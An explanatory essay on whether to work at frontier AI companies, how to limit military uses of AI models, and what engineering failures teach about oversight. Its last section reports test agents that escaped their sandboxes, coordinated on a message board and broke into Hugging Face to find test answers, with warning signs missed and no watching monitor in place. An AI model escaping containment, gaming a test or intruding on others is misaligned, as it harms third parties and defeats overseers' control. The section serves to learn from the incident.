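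Whether a careful leader helps depends on how much it speeds up the whole industry. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company builds advanced AI first and 15% if a rival does. A strong research team that raises the careful company's chance of being first by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points. But if the team's work also speeds up the industry, leaving less time for safety research and adding 0.1 points to the risk whoever is first, the team has made disaster more likely. Nobody knows the real figures. Carlsmith thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it, but says he is less sure than he'd like to be, and notes that a fair comparison has to include what all its staff would otherwise be doing.

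### The case against joining

Chan, who had to argue that joining is unethical, began by arguing that the companies already attract too many people through money and status, and that each extra ordinary employee, on average, speeds up dangerous work. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen makes a related argument about safety researchers. Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and controlling a model also make it easier to sell, that managers can move researchers to product work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

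80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen, replying that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter went further and defended jobs that make models more capable. He argued that if a safety-minded person declines, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take the post, and the company's culture will be worse for it. The point about culture is reasonable, but if making models more capable is harmful, a less skilled replacement would do less harm, which is a reason to decline. This is why the worked example above came to 0.28 units and not 0.20.

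Pay and colleagues may also change what a person believes. Employees at these companies often hold equity, a share in the company that loses value if the work slows down. Chan adds that insiders come to find it hard even to think about ideas such as a pause in development. To guard against such pressures, Carlsmith arranged in advance to write about AI without approval, except about his own work at Anthropic, and tried to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He did not promise to keep the same opinions, since he might learn something. But when an employee's opinions change, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the cause was new knowledge or the salary.

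One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wanted Carlsmith to take no equity so that everyone could see he had no conflict of interest. Another replied that a warning may be more credible if it goes against the speaker's financial interest, but still thought it better to have no conflict of interest when addressing the public.

Pace and Chan disagreed most about whether people have better options. Chan pointed to independent research, policy work, and organisations that test models, which struggle to hire because they pay less. Pace guessed that the AI companies employ about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that outside organisations could absorb them. He thought most would instead go to another technology or trading firm. If so, many people would do almost no good elsewhere, but this didn't trouble Pace, because he thought a quiet life was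 better than joining without a good reason.

They ended up closer than their assigned sides suggest. Both accepted that joining can be right in principle and that few people meet the conditions. Chan's impression was that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined citing safety met those conditions, but neither person had surveyed anyone. Even if the true number is ten times higher, anyone who thinks she is an exception should want strong evidence for it.

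### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

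Coxon said that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. He didn't say the work was fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, though press reports often made his criticism sound like an exposé. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners. He worries about systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. He doesn't think today's models could cause extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets.

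Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He also still owns equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown would presumably make less valuable. These facts are good evidence that he was sincere, but they aren't evidence that he is right about the danger.

His earlier choices show how a person's reasons for taking part can gradually stop holding. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend once urged him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he joined Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, then concluded that even earnest safety work couldn't make the project responsible without government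 intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, believed the company was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet to align superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he called the risk from present models low.

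Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, and their different choices may both be defensible because their jobs were different. Coxon's work made models more capable, which was harmful by his own account of the risk, and a company with many talented applicants could easily replace him. Wanting to avoid complicity explains his leaving better than wanting to prevent harm, and he said something close to this himself, that he couldn't be part of it any more. Hubinger works on the problem they both fear. If he is unusually good at it, his leaving could raise the risk. Carlsmith names him as someone who is right to work at Anthropic. However, that defence covers Hubinger's job and not the company's decision to build the technology. It also fails if Ellen is correct that alignment research mainly helps companies go faster.

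Coxon's resignation did have an effect that no replaceability calculation would have predicted. His post drew more than 100 million views, and within days the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Earlier resignations drew far less attention, which matters to anyone considering resigning for the same purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with two people who were more senior in safety work. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and warns that a claim's reach is not evidence of whether it is true.

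### If the danger is not real

Some people think this debate starts from a mistaken view of AI's dangers. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that bottlenecks will take years to solve, so he doubts the "intelligence explosion" is as real as Anthropic's staff think. Andrew Ng, a veteran computer scientist, once compared worrying about AI extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

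Other critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That could explain some statements by executives, but it is a poor explanation of Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic's valuation. Some critics instead see his exit as part of a campaign for stricter rules. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and they helped spread his message.

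If the sceptics are right, the main reason against joining disappears, but so does the main reason people like Carlsmith give for joining, because there is no catastrophe for their safety work to prevent. A frontier AI company would then be more like any other large technology firm. Someone considering a job there would still have to ask about clients whose uses she objects to, including military ones, and about the harms that Olson considers more pressing, such as cyberattacks and the loss of privacy. A person who can't tell who is right can't treat the danger as zero. If she gives the worriers even a one in ten chance of being right about a 10% risk, the chance of everyone dying is 1%, far more than codes or regulators accept.

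### A test to set before joining

Williams, Kutz and MacAskill would give George different advice, and no test can settle their disagreement. Someone who believes that taking part is wrong whatever good it does should decline. For anyone who thinks the good could justify taking part, a four-part written test makes self-deception harder.

An engineer deciding whether to join a project should first state how her work will do good, specifically enough that she could later tell if it hadn't. "I will be a voice for safety" is too vague. If she is joining to improve the monitoring of coding agents, she could write that she means to reduce the time before anyone sees a dangerous action from 30 minutes to one minute. She should also explain why the person who would otherwise get the job wouldn't do the same. George fails this test because his only way of doing good is to work slowly, and he couldn't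 tell his employer about it.

Next, she writes down her limits, before she has a salary to protect. For example, she might leave if managers move more than half her time to speeding up models, or if the company releases a model over its own safety team's written objection. Carlsmith said publicly that being unable to write as freely as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave, although he is the one who will judge whether that has happened.

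Because of that weakness, outsiders should check the limits. Pace suggested that the employee meet every quarter with a personal board of three people, and be bound to quit if two of them advised it. He thought that if a company refused to hire someone on those terms, nobody could ethically work there. Chan doubted that people would make such promises or keep them, but both agreed that somebody should try it. The board members need to have no stake in the company, and since they can't see confidential material, the limits should depend as far as possible on facts that are public or that she is free to tell them. She should settle what she may tell them before she signs the contract, and find out what legal protection she would have if she spoke out.

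Finally, she needs a date on which she will leave unless she can show the board that the mechanism is working. Without one, she can always wait for a better moment to object. At a company like Anthropic, where the first equity vests after six months, the fifth month would be sensible, because she would have seen how the company works and would not yet have the money to lose.

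## Setting limits on what clients may do with the work

People working on a project sometimes find the work sound but object to what one customer wants to do with it, most often in war or surveillance. The designer of the county's road bridge can refuse the job if she knows the bridge will carry an army into an unjust war, but she can't choose who crosses it once it opens. An engineer offered a contract for missile parts can tell from the drawings what the product is for, and can settle the matter by accepting or refusing the contract.

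A general-purpose AI model is harder to restrict because the same product has many uses. An army can use it to schedule truck repairs, translate documents, search citizens' location records and suggest targets. The maker can't prevent the last two uses by leaving out a part, and refusing to sell to the army would also prevent the harmless ones.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can scan customers' requests and block some of them, which is more control than any bridge engineer has. But a company may not see how armed forces use its model, because they do secret work on networks cut off from the public internet. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, guesses in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Google supplies servers that run its Gemini model inside such a network and send nothing back. If he is right, Google knows as little about what the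 military does with Gemini as a bridge's designer knows about the cargo of the trucks that cross it.

### Making a limit enforceable

A company that wants to sell to such a customer but exclude some uses has to take several steps, each of which can fail. It has to name those uses, write them into the contract, find a way to check compliance, keep a right to withdraw, and decide in advance what it will do if the customer refuses its terms.

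A restriction can easily name the wrong activity. Turner points out that surveillance means collecting data, while he worries mainly about AI being used for profiling, which means drawing conclusions from the data, such as who dislikes the government. A ban on surveillance might still allow a client to use a model to profile millions of people from records that a data broker had already collected. Turner wrote a 25-page framework for Google that instead bars turning bulk data into intelligence on individuals who aren't already under investigation. It also bars using AI in systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate human control over each engagement".

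People can also disagree about what "appropriate" means. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, a human operator can hardly check them for errors. If a system suggests 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, one officer approving them all has two minutes for each. A clearer exclusion would limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

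A contract can fail to limit the customer because its general permission is too broad or its verbs are too weak. Under "all lawful uses", the customer may do whatever the law allows, and the customer's own lawyers are the first to judge what that is. Legislators wrote most surveillance law when nobody had time to read everything the state could lawfully collect, and an AI model can now read it all without breaking any law. An exclusion named in the contract applies even where no law forbids the use. But it binds the customer only if it is worded as "will not" or "shall not", because the customer can ignore a "should not" without breaching the contract. Engineers' codes use "shall" for the same reason.

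Random checks of a customer's requests are much better at catching mass surveillance, which takes many requests, than at catching a few autonomous attacks. Suppose an auditor reads a random 1% of the requests and recognizes every forbidden one. The auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one if the customer makes 300 forbidden requests, but only about an 18% chance if it makes 20. In secret work the auditor also needs a security clearance, and Turner proposes a neutral, cleared auditor whom both sides accept.

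A right to withdraw gives a company little control if it can be used only after a breach and the contract allows nearly everything. A responsible company would also agree to give the customer notice before withdrawing, because soldiers who rely on a model could die if its maker switched it off during an operation. The use the company objects to might continue during the notice period.

A company needs to know beforehand whether it would give up a contract rather than drop an exclusion the customer rejects, and whether it could survive the loss. Otherwise it will have to choose under a deadline, when what it would lose by refusing is obvious and the harm is still hypothetical.

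### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to improve drone strikes. Several employees quit and thousands signed a petition against it. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, Google let the contract lapse and promised to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance. The pledge covered weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". A lawyer could have argued that this wording didn't cover a general-purpose model, since injuring people is not its principal purpose.

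When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

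These promises weakened as Google sold more to governments. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that Google took no decisive action. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored a post announcing new AI principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He said that the world had become more dangerous, nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and companies needed to work with governments.

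Hassabis also said that the principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that weighing benefits against harms, though sensible, does not give employees or customers a limit they can rely on. Hassabis argues more convincingly elsewhere that people who set strict limits years ahead will probably set them in the wrong places. That is a reason to specify how the limits can change and who must agree, but Google could delete its pledge alone because it had never promised anyone else to keep it.

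### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the department asked to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in either. By his account, the exclusions would have ruled out hardly any uses the department wanted. The dispute was more about who would decide whether a particular use was excluded.

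Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree. According to Turner, Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract, label the company a supply chain risk, and use emergency powers to make it supply Claude anyway. A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier that could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

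Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But it held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing military tasks the Pentagon considered authorized.

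The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, denied that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" counts as a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Open restrictions differ from a saboteur's hidden ones because a customer who has read them can plan around them or buy from someone else.

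Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

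Anthropic kept its limits, but in doing so it took risks that few suppliers could be sure of surviving. It gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. One reader of Turner's essay notes that the company also didn't know whether Amazon and Google would keep selling it computing power, though both did.

### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

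OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract, whose main clauses OpenAI published, permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The weapons clause is binding, but it forbids little that the law and the Pentagon's own policy don't already forbid.

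OpenAI says later changes in law or policy won't loosen its contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the published clauses give a date for only one policy, a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere they mention "applicable" law and directives, which a court might read as whatever applies at the time.

Critics soon noticed that the surveillance clause did not mention data bought from commercial brokers. Employees publicly questioned the deal, and some customers moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*). On 2 March OpenAI announced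 new wording, though Axios reported the next day that nobody had formally signed it. Under the new wording, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through the use of bought data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

The amendment is an improvement. OpenAI was able to make it within days because it had published the clauses, which let critics point to the exact gap. But the word "intentionally" still leaves a gap. If an analyst has the model search foreigners' messages and the model also profiles the Americans who wrote to them, the department could say it didn't intend the profiling.

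OpenAI's contract is stronger in its means of checking than in its wording. The company runs the model in the cloud rather than on military devices, controls the filters, and has staff with security clearances on the project. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI argues that this arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. That may be true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in the cloud can still suggest targets faster than people can check them.

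### Google's employees and Google's contract

In late April 2026, more than 560 Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. About two-fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division, and more than 18 were senior staff. They wanted a complete refusal because they thought classified uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner signed, although he would have drawn the line elsewhere, because refusing everything classified also rules out work such as missile defence. But Google could have enforced a complete refusal without seeing anything the military did, which is a great advantage over named exclusions.

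Google signed anyway. According to press reports that Turner quotes, it also has to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's on every point except the general permission, which is nearly the same:

| | OpenAI's contract, with the March 2026 wording | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
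| Autonomous weapons | The model "will not" direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The model "should not" serve them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through bought data | The model "should not" serve mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google helps to adjust them on request |
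| Sight of the uses | Cloud service, with cleared OpenAI staff | Apparently limited, according to a former employee |
| Power to stop a use | OpenAI can end the contract after a breach | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

### What Turner's campaign achieved

Turner spent the months before the deal trying to prevent it, and his essay describes his efforts in unusual detail. It is one party's account, and the people he criticizes may remember events differently. He leaves out most of what people told him privately, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of those exchanges and should weigh them accordingly.

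Most of Turner's efforts failed. In February he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud about Google's work for immigration agencies, and none of them replied. Leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI said from the stage at one of its conferences that they would poll members on a statement supporting Anthropic, but no poll or statement followed. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate Turner's framework. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said he wouldn't hear back for months, and Google signed before then.

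His clearest success was with an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic. He recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories and approached Dean, who signed. Turner quotes a March report in *The New York Times* that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018, and that the signatures had added to their concern. This is better evidence than Turner's own impression, because it comes from people on the other side of the negotiations. It also means that the 2018 protest was still affecting the Pentagon eight years later. But the officials' reluctance didn't add any binding limit to the contract.

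Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to resign, reasoning that Google would mind losing one irreplaceable person more than a hundred replaceable ones. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat, but Pichai could have heard the threat and signed anyway. Dean left in August to start a company, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the deal.

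Google's internal ethics review had more effect on a different project. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after advancing in it. Bloomberg, which Turner also quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers could see exactly what that product was for, whereas under a general contract for "any lawful government purpose", no particular use has to be submitted to them.

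### The resignations of October 2026

Turner left Google DeepMind in June, and in October two more researchers resigned over military work. Sofia Liguori, who had worked there for three years as a research engineer in London, told the BBC that the company's growing push for military AI made her "feel ashamed to work at Google", according to NDTV. Andreas Kirsch said that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and limited knowledge of how the Pentagon deploys it. He also considers current models "not robust enough" for such work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

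Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI principles, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns. It has also said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This does not answer Kirsch, because a review before signing can't show how the customer uses the model afterwards, though he and Liguori were objecting to what the contract allows. IBTimes UK notes that the reporting doesn't establish that Google's models select targets on their own.

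### Whether a supplier should decide

Many people think a company should not set such limits, because voters can choose and remove the government but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes essential to an operation and then reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

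Thayer's distinction is a good one, but it supports settling the exclusions before anyone depends on the product, not abolishing them. A supplier that states its limits at the start leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had that freedom, since it later announced agreements with eight other technology companies. A supplier's right to decline is worth little, though, if using it leads to a blacklisting. Seventeen former national security officials warn that the September ruling lets the Pentagon punish a company for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

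The democratic argument is also stronger against some limits than others. A developer who says her model isn't reliable enough to fire weapons without human involvement is judging something within her competence, as an engineer does when she posts a bridge's weight limit, and overriding her doesn't make the model more reliable. When she refuses to help with lawful surveillance, she is relying on her conscience, and she has no more expertise on that question than other citizens. She may still refuse, but she has less reason to expect the government to defer to her.

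Legislation would satisfy much of both sides' case, because elected representatives would set the limits and no one would have to trust companies to keep them. Turner's framework allows Google to drop its own exclusions if Congress passes substantial laws on the same uses. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after the amendment that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies (TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). Until such laws exist, "all lawful uses" leaves many decisions to the department that wants to use the model, so democratic control over those decisions is weak.

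Others argue that defence work can be a duty. Soldiers protect the engineers who refuse to arm them, and an undefended democracy may lose to a state with no scruples about surveillance. OpenAI says that the American military "absolutely needs" strong AI models because its potential adversaries are adopting them. This is a serious reason to help, and it defeats the view that all military work is wrong. But Turner answers that someone who accepts this argument can still provide technology for uses that defend a democracy and withhold it from uses that threaten it. For example, an engineer can work on missile defence without helping to profile dissidents. Turner's reply is weaker for autonomous weapons, because an enemy whose drones don't wait for human approval might have a real advantage.

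Finally, a refusal may pass the contract to a less careful supplier. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework and that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its model regardless. One company's refusal then prevents little, because another supplier would take its place, although Turner thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have obtained better terms if they had held out together. The argument for accepting the contract also assumes that a careful supplier can still limit how its work is used after signing. OpenAI has some claim to this, because it runs the filters and can see at least part of what happens. Under the terms reported for Google, the company can neither see most uses nor stop them, so its care makes little difference to what the military gets.

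## Keeping a project safe while it runs

The people in charge of a project can see much of what goes wrong while it runs and can usually stop it, so they have duties that last until the work is finished. A supplier, by contrast, may have no way of seeing what a client does with its product after delivery.

The engineer who designs the county's road bridge has to stay within her competence. This can get harder after work starts, because the project may need knowledge that nobody expected. She checks every change to the design as carefully as the original, and has someone outside her team review the parts whose failure could kill people. If a girder slips from a crane and hits nobody, she records it and finds out why, since the same cause could kill someone next time. If she finds a mistake in her calculations, she tells the client and whoever can protect the people it endangers.

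She also decides beforehand when to stop. A useful stopping rule includes a measurement, a limit, a person with the authority to stop work, and the evidence that would justify restarting. For example, the crew might stop lifting if a girder sags five millimetres more than calculated. The site foreman could order this without asking anyone, but work would restart only when the designer and an independent checker both agreed. Without such a rule, the foreman would have to decide while a crane stood idle and a manager asked about the schedule.

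### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200, according to later Missouri records that btw.media cites. Earlier federal and medical counts are lower.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, each steel rod ran from the roof through a beam under the upper walkway to one under the lower walkway, and a nut under each beam held that beam up. If each walkway put a load P on a rod, the top of the rod carried 2P, but the connection at the upper beam carried only P because its nut held up only the upper walkway.

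The steel fabricator, Havens, objected to this design. According to *Engineering Ethics* (2011), a course for practising engineers, rods of that length weren't readily available, and Havens would have had to thread each one along its whole length to get a nut up to the fourth floor. The walkways were built instead with two shorter rods in place of each long one, the first running from the roof to the upper beam and the second from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The nut under the upper beam now had to hold both walkways, so the load on that connection doubled. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper one's grip has to hold twice as much, even though the load on the rope hasn't changed.

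The National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, investigated and estimated the load at the moment of collapse from the weight of the wreckage and a videotape that showed how many people were on the lower walkway. The connection failed under about 21,000 pounds, at most 31% of the nearly 69,000 pounds that a connection designed to the city's building code should have withstood.

The original design would have had only about 60% of the expected strength, so it broke the code too. Comparing the new drawing with the old one would have caught the doubled load but not the original weakness. To catch both, someone had to calculate the strength of the connection itself.

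Apparently nobody checked the change. The engineering firm WJE writes that the structural engineers approved it over the phone without analysing it, although *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* records that people disputed what happened in those calls. The engineers later stamped the fabricator's drawings, which showed two rods. They then argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. A Missouri commission rejected this defence in 1985 and found Jack Gillum, who had sealed the plans, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, guilty of gross negligence. Both lost their Missouri licences and their firm lost its authority to practise there, but neither faced criminal charges.

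There had been warnings. Part of the unfinished lobby roof collapsed in October 1979, and the engineers assured the owner that they would check the steel there, but they missed the walkway connection. WJE also relays a report that a worker covering the walkways with drywall noticed a beam bending. Even workers who can't be expected to know what a bent beam means can be told whom to report it to.

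### A secret repair in New York

William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in Manhattan, found his own mistake before anyone was hurt. The 59-storey building opened in 1977. Its outer columns stand under the middle of each side instead of at the corners, which left room for a church beneath one corner. Diagonal steel braces carry the force of the wind to the columns. In 1978, after a student asked about the columns, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of wind striking a corner of the tower, which pushes on two sides at once. The city's code required engineers to consider only wind that hit one side squarely. He calculated that corner winds raised the force in some braces by 40%.

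LeMessurier had also learned that his office had let the contractor bolt the braces together instead of welding them. The building's weight pressed each joint together, and the bolts had to resist only the wind's pull beyond that, so a moderate rise in wind force could greatly increase the load on them. If the wind pulls on a joint with 100 units of force and the building's weight presses it together with 75, the bolts must hold the remaining 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40%, to 140, the bolts must hold 65, which is the 160% increase LeMessurier found.

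He concluded that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint and bring down the tower would come once every 16 years on average. A heavy damper near the top reduced the swaying and lengthened the average interval to 55 years, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. Without the damper, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years is 1 − (15/16)⁵⁰, or about 96%. Even with the damper working, the chance is about 60%. The Eurocode's target for an ordinary structure is a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure over the same period.

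LeMessurier told Citicorp and city officials. From August to October 1978, crews worked at night, welding steel plates over the bolted joints, while forecasters watched for storms and officials prepared to evacuate the area. People who worked in the tower or lived nearby heard only that the welding was a precaution. The full story came out in 1995, in Joe Morgenstern's article in *The New Yorker*.

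Teachers of engineering ethics then held LeMessurier up as a model because he had reported an error that could have ended his career. Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, objected in 2002 that thousands of people had been in danger without knowing it, and that other engineers had been unable to learn from the mistake for 17 years. The officials kept silent because a public warning might have caused panic, and an evacuation plan could protect people without one. But some people who worked in the building might have chosen to work elsewhere until October if they had known about the danger.

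The danger may also have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. In 2019 engineers at NIST recalculated the wind's effects on the tower with modern methods and found that corner winds were less of a threat than he had believed. They recommended re-examining whether the repair had been necessary. Their finding counts against the secrecy but not against his decision to act, since he consulted other experts and had to go by the evidence he had. If he had published his calculations in 1979, when the repair was finished and there was no longer a reason to panic, someone might have found the problem with them decades earlier.

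### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the sandboxes, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

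OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the internal service that held their messages, the security team found evidence of a serious break-in. It closed the routes it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

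Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the outage as a fault in one piece of software and repaired it without asking what had caused it. The May sightings would have shown them that the agents were looking for ways out.

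The test itself made things worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a hopeless task, the more some of them tried things outside its bounds. (A few refused to join in. One described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left.)

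OpenAI had also left off most of the safeguards that protect its customers. It had a good reason to remove the filters that block dangerous requests, because it couldn't measure how good a model is at attacks if the model couldn't attempt them. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, and OpenAI was already using such monitors elsewhere. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

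### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

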